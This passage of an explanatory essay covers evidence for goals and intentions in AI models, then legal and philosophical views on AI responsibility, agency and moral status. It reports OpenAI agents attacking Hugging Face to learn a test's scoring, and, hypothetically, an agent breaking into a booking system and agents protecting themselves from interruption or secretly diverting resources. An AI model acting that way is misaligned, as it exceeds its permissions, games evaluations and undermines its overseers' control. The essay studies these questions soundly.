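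The rhyme is an outcome, and "switch" is at least a plan of action, but most of the success rates that Gurnee and colleagues report are for other concepts. For example, when the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represents "spider" as an intermediate step before answering "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in that step changes the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These results show that the content of an inner state can redirect a model's reasoning, but "spider" doesn't represent an outcome that the model is trying to bring about.

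Some behaviour that looks purposeful doesn't depend on these states. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place. Replacing the states for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break, but it did change the model's answer from "46" to "65" when they asked how long a line was. The model must still have used information about length to break its lines, so a failed intervention rules out only the state that the researchers altered.

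Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) look for goals more directly in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, to write programs that carry out a sequence of two to four tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, whose output encoded the next task. Given this output from three tokens before a task began, the model could describe the task correctly more than 90% of the time.

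They then copied the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. The model began to carry out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases, and in about 87% on average. Another language model judged these results and gave credit for partly completed tasks. Code for the same task looks quite different in the two programming languages, so the copied state seems to represent the task rather than a particular sequence of tokens.

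When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 heads from reading the instructions, the model could still do most of the tasks, so other heads can evidently take over. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. They also found that the model probably rebuilds its goal at each token, by rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written so far, rather than carrying the goal over from the previous token. They could make the model switch tasks halfway through by changing what the heads read from the instructions.

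In this experiment, the person who wrote the prompt chose the goals, and those goals were operations to perform rather than outcomes to achieve. Models of this size also didn't reliably overcome obstacles that the researchers introduced. The experiment is good evidence for inner states that resemble intentions, but it doesn't show that the model weighs the results of different actions.

### Chance in the choice of words

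A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate step usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. This randomness might suggest that the model is more like the roulette wheel than the person at the knob.

A language model's output probabilities may depend on an outcome it represents. Suppose that a model ends a line with "rabbit" 60% of the time and with "habit" 30% of the time, and that suppressing its plan for "rabbit" raises "habit" to 80%. You would learn little from one line per condition, because either could easily end with "habit". In 500 lines per condition, you would expect about 150 to end with "habit" without the suppression and about 400 with it. Lindsey and colleagues used 500 samples in this way to estimate how their interventions changed the last word. By contrast, changing what anyone represents would not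 alter a fair roulette wheel's 18 in 37 chance of red.

Researchers can also turn off the random step and always take the most probable token, as Lindsey and colleagues did when the model wrote the line about the rabbit. This makes the model deterministic but doesn't change how it computes the probabilities. Random picks do affect later words, because each word becomes part of the model's input for the next. An unlikely word early in a line may make the planned rhyme unworkable, so that the model has to find another.

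### What general competence implies

Examining and changing a system's internal states takes a lot of work, and outside researchers often can't do it because companies keep the weights private. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that we can learn something about what a system represents from its competence alone.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its rules never change, the agent can see its whole state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences, and it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability p, this one must achieve it with probability at least p(1 − δ), where δ is its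 failure rate.

The theorem says that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how the environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that running a heater for ten minutes only sometimes warms a room. We could ask an agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts: that the heater works at most 40 times, or that it works more than 40 times. A competent agent will usually choose the goal that is easier to achieve. If we repeat the question with other numbers in place of 40, we can estimate how often the heater works from the number at which the agent's choice changes.

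Suppose the heater works half the time and the agent has a failure rate of 10%. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07, and if it can handle 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.007. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore encode more accurate information about their environment.

With n = 1, the formula gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action and still encode nothing about these probabilities. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a bimetallic thermostat contains a model of the room.

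They also tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover the environment's rules with a small average error. This error shrank as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. The theorem doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result holds there too.

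The theorem shows that a model can be recovered from what the agent would do, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions without predicting anything. Such tables are practical only in simple environments, as Adlam and colleagues argued, so a real system with this competence probably does some modelling. We still need experiments like the one on the Sokoban network to find out whether it does.

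### Measuring goals from behaviour

People already attribute motives to AI agents. In August 2026, for example, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to understand how a test scored them, not to steal the test's answers. Researchers have tried to make such judgments more exact by measuring goal-directedness.

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring a system's goal-directedness by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. Random behaviour scores lowest, and always taking the best action scores highest. But a system may also score badly because it lacks the skill to reach a goal it is pursuing. Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to measure a model's abilities first, then compare what it achieves with what those abilities would allow.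 If separate tests of its skills suggest that a model could solve 80 of 100 puzzles, but it solves only 40, it is using about half of its ability. A less skilled model that could solve only 40 and solved them all would be more goal-directed. They found that goal-directedness in language models was distinct from performance and fairly consistent across tasks.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes to a goal square. The model chose the best move less often in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

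In some mazes the model needed to collect a key and open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves in these mazes were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in about 67% of runs. It reached the goal in about 71% of runs with the key present and about 76% without it.

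This resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The prompt described what keys and doors did, so the model had the information it needed to ignore the key. But we can't determine from its behaviour alone whether it was following an association between keys and success or wrongly expected to need the key later.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode a rough map of the maze from inside the model, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is bad in the actual maze may make sense if the map puts the goal in the wrong place, so comparing moves with both the map and the maze can help distinguish a false belief from a missing goal. But decoding a map doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its moves.

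### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that such measurements show only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it.

To test behaviour for a goal, we first have to say exactly what the goal is. Suppose a mouse in a maze keeps going towards some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or to stop being hungry, and all of these goals would lead it along the same path. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

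Probes avoid some of these problems, but they work only if we can recognise a goal inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems may encode the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned by looking at its raw numbers. The program did no better than chance. They also mention evidence that mice learning a structured task represent their progress through it, so an animal may reach a goal without representing the goal itself.

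The interventions on AI systems partly address this. A probe's reading of an inner state is more than an assumption if we can use it to predict what will happen when we change that state. In the Sokoban network, the trained vectors passed this test far more often than the untrained ones. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the one network they were studying, so they didn't need a code that all networks share. The experiment with 1,000 networks gives good reason to doubt that anyone can build a universal goal detector, but it doesn't rule out that individual networks represent their goals.

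Richens and colleagues raise a different worry, that using such interventions to prove that an agent has a world model may be circular. An agent that adapts sensibly when we change its inner model must already have one, so assuming that it will adapt presupposes the conclusion. But experimenters can test whether it adapts, and some interventions fail. The Sokoban network ignored the new route for the box in about a fifth of levels even at the most responsive layer, and Ma and Rui found that most of their models didn't rely on the information at the line break.

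Interventions help less in deciding exactly what a state represents. The "rabbit" feature could stand for the word or for the animal. In one poem that Lindsey and colleagues print, adding this feature produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that it is at least partly about the animal. But the "green" feature also responds to misspellings of "green", which suggests that this feature is about the word. More experiments could separate these possibilities, but each answer would leave finer distinctions to test, as with the mouse and the cheese.

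Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that what a goal is about can depend on the outside world. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, although it has always found cheese. Changing the state in its head might send it to a different corner of the maze, but wouldn't show whether the state stands for cheese or for yellow things. Putting a yellow toy in one corner and white cheese in another would be a better test. If the mouse ran to the toy, we would still have to decide whether it had found what it was looking for or had made a mistake.

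## What the distinction means for responsibility and moral status

We hold a person responsible for what she does on purpose, but not a stone for where it lands. We also think we owe her something for her own sake. If some AI systems act through representations of outcomes, either attitude might be appropriate towards them too.

### Where the law stops tracing causes back

If someone drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames until the forest burns down, we say he burned it down. But if the flames are dying when a stranger pours petrol on them, we say the stranger burned the forest down, although the cigarette was just as necessary.

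In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found a principle behind both everyday judgments and court decisions. If a second person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts to exploit a situation that someone else created, the second act usually counts as the cause of the harm instead of the first. Lawyers call the second act a new intervening act. The principle doesn't apply to people who act under threat, because they don't act freely. It also doesn't apply to a nurse who gives a patient what she thinks is medicine after a murderer has switched the bottles, because she doesn't know the facts.

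In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in the case of Simon Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man. The man injected himself and died. The court quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an informed adult who had chosen to inject himself.

The principle is about how far back to trace a harm when we assign it to someone. It allows that the stranger's act had causes. He wouldn't have poured the petrol if there had been no fire, and by Woodward's test the cigarette is still a cause of the forest's destruction.

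The stranger differs from the breeze because he represents the burning forest, and that representation guides what he does. But intentional causation isn't enough to displace an earlier cause. The nurse also acts intentionally, guided by a representation of her patient getting better, and she doesn't displace the earlier cause. The stranger displaces the smoker as the cause because he knows what harm he is doing.

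One person's free and informed act doesn't always excuse someone whose earlier conduct led to it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for the theft of jewellery from a house he had left unlocked. The thief acted freely, but theft was the very harm the decorator should have guarded against. Someone who hires a killer is also guilty of murder, however freely the killer acts.

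### How people judge chains that run through a decision

People without legal training also tend to stop at a deliberate act when they trace the causes of an event. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, describe research from 2009 in which Denis Hilton and colleagues asked people to name the cause of an event in a story. People traced the chain of causes back to an intentional act and chose that, even if something very unusual had happened after it. Perhaps they thought of agents as unmoved movers, much as O'Connor does. But the acts were usually also wrong or very careless, which could explain the result equally well.

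Nagel and Stephan designed two experiments on causal chains with a decision in the middle. In the first, 139 people saw a table of ten pupils in which one sex got high grades in a sports class and the other low ones. They rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's gender was crucial for the grade. Half then learned that the pupils with high grades were more muscular or more agile. The other half learned that the teacher liked one sex better. Everyone saw a second table that confirmed the explanation and rated the same sentence again.

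Ratings for gender fell more in the teacher group than in the other group. The participants knew that the teacher's liking depended on the pupils' gender, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how closely the variables went together. They still treated the teacher's liking as a rival explanation, but muscles and agility as the means by which gender affected the grade.

The second experiment separated deliberateness from wrongness. It had 201 participants, who read about a funfair swing on which a red light came on for heavy passengers, who then had to get off. There were four versions of the explanation:

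| What turned on the light | Did the passenger's weight lose importance? |
|---|---|
| A scale inside the swing, as a safety device | This was the baseline for comparison |
| An operator who judged the passenger too heavy to be safe | No more than with the scale |
| An operator who disliked heavy people and enjoyed embarrassing them | More than with the scale |
| A computer reacting to faults in the power supply, so that the link with weight was a coincidence | More than with the scale |

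The careful operator acts just as deliberately as the spiteful one, but participants treated him much like the scale. With the spiteful operator, weight lost about as much importance as when it had nothing to do with the light. Nagel and Stephan conclude that a deliberate act doesn't displace an earlier cause unless it also violates a norm. They suggest that a norm violation may have this effect because the link between weight and the light then depends on one odd individual, and would disappear if almost anyone else had his job.

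The evidence is fairly thin. The differences were small, and the overall test for a difference between the four versions was not significant, so the conclusion rests on comparisons Nagel and Stephan planned in advance. They also asked what explains a pattern, not who is responsible for a harm.

Their conclusion fits the law better than it might seem to. A firefighter who burns a strip of forest to stop a fire from spreading acts deliberately, but we would still blame the loss of that strip on the person who started the fire by dropping a cigarette. Hart and Honoré would agree, because they don't count an act as fully free if someone does it out of duty or to avert a danger.

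### What people mean by "intentionally"

If an AI system causes harm, people will want to know whether it did so intentionally. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) proposes that, in everyday use, an agent did something intentionally to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. This is close to intentional causation from mind to world, but it is a theory of how people use the word "intentionally".

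They add that the attitude has to work in the normal way, by affecting what the agent decides to do. In one of their examples, a king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he wants a bridge, and they build it without asking him. His desire caused the bridge, but he decided nothing, so he didn't build it intentionally. The frightened climber's desire also has its effect without his deciding anything.

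Quillien and German first gave 195 people 19 sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating". Half rated how intentional each event was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it. The two groups' average ratings for the sentences were almost perfectly correlated (0.96).

Two further studies used harder cases. In one, with 201 participants, a woman is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she runs him over. In one version she recognises him and accelerates, and in the other she doesn't know who he is and brakes too late. The other study, with 198 participants, used a case that the philosopher Joshua Knobe made famous. The chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other.

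| Story | Rating scale | "Did it intentionally" | "The agent's attitude caused it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver recognises Bob | 1 to 7 | 6.78 | 6.17 |
| The driver doesn't recognise Bob | 1 to 7 | 2.76 | 3.48 |
| The chairman's programme does harm | 1 to 9 | 7.26 | 7.23 |
| The chairman's programme helps | 1 to 9 | 3.06 | 4.42 |

Bob would have survived in both versions if the driver hadn't wanted to kill him. Quillien and German think people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone differently. In most alternatives to the accident, the driver wants Bob dead but doesn't meet him, so her desire seems to have little to do with his death.

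They explain the chairman's case in a similar way. People expect a chairman to care about the environment, so they imagine one who does. That chairman would have stopped the harmful programme but not the helpful one, so the real chairman's indifference seems to be a cause of the harm but not of the benefit.

A third study suggests people can judge an action intentional even if the agent didn't expect to succeed. It used three stories, including one about a bowler who wrongly believes the pins weigh 200 pounds each but knocks them all down. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 66 participants gave an average rating of 2.24 for whether the agents believed they would succeed, but 4.64 for whether they acted intentionally.

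Ratings of intention and causation don't match exactly. In the studies of the driver and the chairman, changing the story affected judgments of intention more than judgments of causation, so something besides perceived causation may be involved. But the ratings match closely enough to suggest that people ask roughly the question that defines intentional causation, and that their answers also depend on how they think an agent ought to feel.

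The test that Ward and colleagues proposed implies that the chairman doesn't intend the harm, because he would still want the profits if the environment were going to suffer anyway. An engineer who applied that test to an AI system might report that it did not intend a harmful side effect, while most of the public said that it caused the harm intentionally.

### When an AI system comes in the middle of the chain

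*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes an AI agent that someone asks to buy a cinema ticket. Without further instructions, it checks film times and reviews, considers what the user likes and buys the ticket. Suppose that the film is sold out and the agent breaks into the cinema's booking system to get a seat. Neither the user nor the developer asked for this. If the break-in counts as a new intervening act, perhaps neither of them is responsible.

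Hart and Honoré's principle concerns human beings, so it would have to be extended to cover the agent. Even then, the developer would be in much the same position as the decorator. Chai and Railton explain that people use such agents because they can't specify every step in advance. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the car has to work out the rest. Chai and Railton list harmful plans an agent might form along the way, such as protecting itself from interruption or secretly diverting resources to itself. Guarding against such known risks is part of the developer's job, so it would be strange to excuse the developer because one of them came about.

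The user's responsibility depends on what she asked for and what she could foresee. If she told the agent to get a seat by any means, she resembles the person who hires a killer. If she made an ordinary request, she has done little wrong, but that would be true whether or not the agent's act displaced hers as the cause. The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes treating such cases as collaborations in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. On this view, the system can exercise a kind of agency without taking responsibility away from anyone.

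Nagel and Stephan's results suggest that the public might see it differently. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and the system rejects people from one district. If it is applying the bank's own rule, people will probably treat it like the scale in the swing and blame the bank. If it picked up an odd bias in training, they may treat it like the spiteful operator and see the system itself as the explanation. The bank would then escape some blame for a fault it could have tested for. This is only a prediction, because no one in these experiments judged an AI system.

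Chai and Railton also consider holding AI agents themselves accountable, much as we hold companies accountable. Courts and regulators can fine a company, withdraw its licence or break it up, although it has no unified mind and no moral emotions. Chai and Railton think it is enough that a company can pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and respond to incentives, all of which an AI agent might also do.

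The comparison with companies has a weakness. A fine works on a company because the people who run or own it don't want to lose money, but an AI agent usually owns nothing, so its owner would pay. We could instead retrain the agent or shut it down, but that is also what we do with a faulty machine. Holding an AI agent accountable needn't excuse its developer, just as punishing a company doesn't automatically excuse its directors.

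### Positions on AI agency

Whether an AI system could be responsible for anything depends partly on whether it is an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether it is one, even when they agree about what it does, because they have different views of what agency requires besides representation.

Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that some AI systems may have free will. He sets three conditions: the system must act on beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. List also defended, with Menzies, the idea that a person's intention can be a cause.

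The second condition seems impossible for a computer running a deterministic program to meet. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose 100 electronic states of a computer all correspond to the same beliefs and goals, and 70 of them lead it to start a heater while 30 lead it to wait. Both actions are possible given the computer's beliefs and goals, even though its exact electronic state allows only one. List holds that what is possible given an agent's beliefs and goals is what matters for free will, because we explain choices by citing them.

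An incompatibilist will say that the computer still can't do anything else, and that we have only left out the details that determine what it does. If leaving out details is enough to give the computer other possibilities, a rock balanced on a mountain peak has two possibilities as well, and List can exclude the rock only because it has no beliefs or goals. But then beliefs and goals are most of what distinguishes a choice from the rock's fall, and the possibilities add little.

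List denies that a thermostat has free will, because treating it as a mechanical device explains it at least as well. He attributes free will only where treating a system as a chooser explains it better than any alternative we could use in practice. This seems to imply that a complicated AI system could lose its free will if researchers found a simple mechanical explanation of it. List would answer that a good explanation is evidence of a capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The researchers would then have discovered that the system never had free will.

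Many AI systems act only after someone prompts them, but List doesn't think this disqualifies them as agents. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He also separates free will from moral responsibility, which in his view also requires the ability to think in moral terms. Most animals have free will without moral responsibility, and an AI system might too.

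Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the yes-or-no question with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: at a minimum, the system seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them despite disturbances. At a higher level, it compares the expected values of actions, as the rats in the devaluation experiments seem to do.
- *Autonomy*: it starts acting without anyone's prompting, and at a higher level it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
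- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its decisions.
- *Planning*: it has learned that some results are worth pursuing because of what they lead to later.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's account it can do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

A system can therefore score high on one dimension of agency and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes has very little efficacy but scores high on the other dimensions. Dung gave language models low scores for autonomy and efficacy, but he was considering models that only reply with text. A model that can run programs and send messages has more of both. The thermostat seems to meet Dung's definition of minimal goal-directedness, but it has no planning or intentionality.

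Chai and Railton also prefer a profile to a single scale, and theirs has seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, forming expectations about the value of actions, making decisions, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this more or less independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency because it only gives fixed responses. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the room for dust has modest agency. It differs from a speck of dust drifting in a draught, even if both follow the same path. The thermostat belongs with the light switch, while the forecasting controller has at least the first five capacities.

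*Transforming Agency* by Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) sets a different kind of requirement. They deny that language models are autonomous agents, for three reasons. A language model is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals. And it does not fully originate its interactions with its surroundings. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own.

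This position doesn't depend on how much a language model represents, because a bacterium can meet such requirements without representing anything, and a model could fail them even if it represented the whole world in detail. The interventions on planned words and routes therefore can't refute Barandiaran and Almendros, since they test a model's representations, which Barandiaran and Almendros don't treat as decisive.

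Their second condition is open to challenge. An employee who works towards her manager's goals is still an agent, so having someone else's goals can't rule out agency altogether. They could reply that she adopted the manager's goals because of goals of her own, such as earning a living. Chai and Railton agree that people currently set most of the goals of AI agents, but don't think this is essential to being an AI agent.

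Among these authors, only List explicitly gives a verdict on the thermostat. The table's other verdicts come from applying each position's conditions to the thermostat.

| Position | What it requires besides representation | Verdict on the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| List | Alternatives, control, and a description as a chooser that explains more than a mechanical one | No free will |
| Dung | For minimal agency, only stable pursuit of some state, with or without representation. For the fullest agency, planning and reflection on reasons | A minimal agent |
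| Chai and Railton | Goals, expectations, decisions, plans, learning and independence, each in some degree | Very little agency |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Producing itself, generating its own norms, and being the source of its interactions | Not an autonomous agent |

### From agency to moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog would matter even if nobody cared about it, unlike a painting, which may be worth protecting but only because people care about it. The usual explanation is that a dog is sentient, meaning it can have pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences. Dung reports that several philosophers now take seriously the idea that some form of agency would be enough for moral status, even without consciousness.

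Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues gave this idea a prominent place in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), alongside a separate argument from consciousness. The argument from agency runs roughly as follows:

1. Any being with robust agency has moral status.
2. Certain computational features, such as some kinds of planning and reasoning, are enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems will soon have those features.
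4. So some AI systems will soon have moral status.

Long and colleagues claim only that there is a realistic chance that the premises are true, and that companies should prepare for that possibility. If someone gave the first premise a 20% chance, and the other two together a 30% chance if the first is true, she would give the argument a 6% chance of being sound. That may be enough to justify some precautions, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

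"Robust agency" means pursuing goals through certain mental states and processes, and Long and colleagues leave open which ones. In the least demanding version they consider, an agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding versions also require the ability to reflect on these states and assess them rationally.

The moral conclusion depends mostly on the first premise, which needs its own support. One might argue that a being with goals has interests, because events can help or frustrate its goals, and that any being with interests matters for its own sake. This would explain why agency matters morally, but it would also apply to much simpler systems than Long and colleagues have in mind.

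### The thermostat as a test

A thermostat set to 20 °C has a goal in Dung's minimal sense. Someone who opens a window on a freezing night and leaves it open until morning frustrates that goal. If minimal agency were enough for moral status, she would need a good reason to do this to the thermostat, even setting aside the cost of heating and the comfort of anyone in the room. Even if each thermostat mattered only a tiny bit, there are so many of them that their combined interests might outweigh a person's, if such interests add up.

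This is a good reason to reject the idea that minimal agency is sufficient for moral status. Dung also rejects it. He thinks a system must prefer some things and avoid others to have any interests based on agency, but that these interests need not matter *to it* in the morally relevant sense. The thermostat is therefore a counterexample to a careless version of the first premise, but not to the version in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which requires more robust agency than a strip and a contact provide.

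Neither planning nor comparing represented outcomes seems to be enough for moral status. Planning is a natural candidate if we try to repair the argument by requiring a richer kind of agency, since death is bad for a person partly because it frustrates her plans. But the forecasting controller also plans, and few people would think they had harmed it by switching it off halfway through a schedule. Dung makes the general point that an interest in the distant future doesn't matter morally just because it is about the distant future.

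The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests reflective endorsement, the highest level of Dung's fifth dimension, as a basis for moral status. A being that considers its own goals and decides to stand by them has begun to care about them, so it may matter whether it achieves them. Reflective endorsement can't be necessary for moral status, because babies and most animals probably aren't capable of it, but the argument from agency requires only that it be sufficient.

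Endorsement is harder to explain if we leave out feeling. Suppose an engineer gives the controller a second program that checks every week whether 20 °C is still a sensible target given the household's budget, and keeps or changes it. The controller now reviews its goal, but it is hard to believe that the controller has begun to matter for its own sake. A defender could say that the second program doesn't hold real beliefs. On the account of belief that Dung adopts, a system with beliefs must be able to combine its information with many different goals, represent objects and their properties, and revise its beliefs in light of new evidence. The defender then has to explain why adding more flexible beliefs would turn reviewing goals into caring about them.

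The other way to repair the argument is to require sentience. This excludes the thermostat, since we have no reason to think it feels cold. It also explains why frustrating a goal is only sometimes bad for a being. A dog that can't reach its food, for example, suffers. But requiring sentience gives up the argument from agency, because agency would then matter only as possible evidence of sentience or because it affects what interests a sentient being has.

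Philosophers who think moral status doesn't require sentience often imagine beings called Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan is conscious and has projects it has thought about carefully, but it never feels pleasure or pain. It seems wrong to kill one for convenience. If it is wrong, sentience in the usual sense isn't necessary for moral status.

This example doesn't show that agency is sufficient, because the Vulcan is conscious, and we may object to killing it for that reason. To test the first premise, we have to imagine a being that plans, reflects and endorses its goals without experiencing anything. People's intuitions about such a being are much less clear. Dung points out that such a being might not be possible in practice, since some forms of agency may require consciousness.

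The two repairs require different evidence about AI. Experiments that alter a system's plans can help establish whether it has the richer agency that one repair requires, though researchers would also need to find out whether the system can reflect on its plans. These experiments provide much less evidence about sentience, which the other repair requires. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experiences, but they add that researchers understand very little about consciousness or its physical basis.

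An entity can also have moral status without responsibility, or the reverse. A baby has moral status but isn't responsible for anything. A company can be responsible for an oil spill, but most people would say the company matters only because of the people it affects. An AI agent could be like the company, responsible in some legal sense for what it does even though no one owes it anything.
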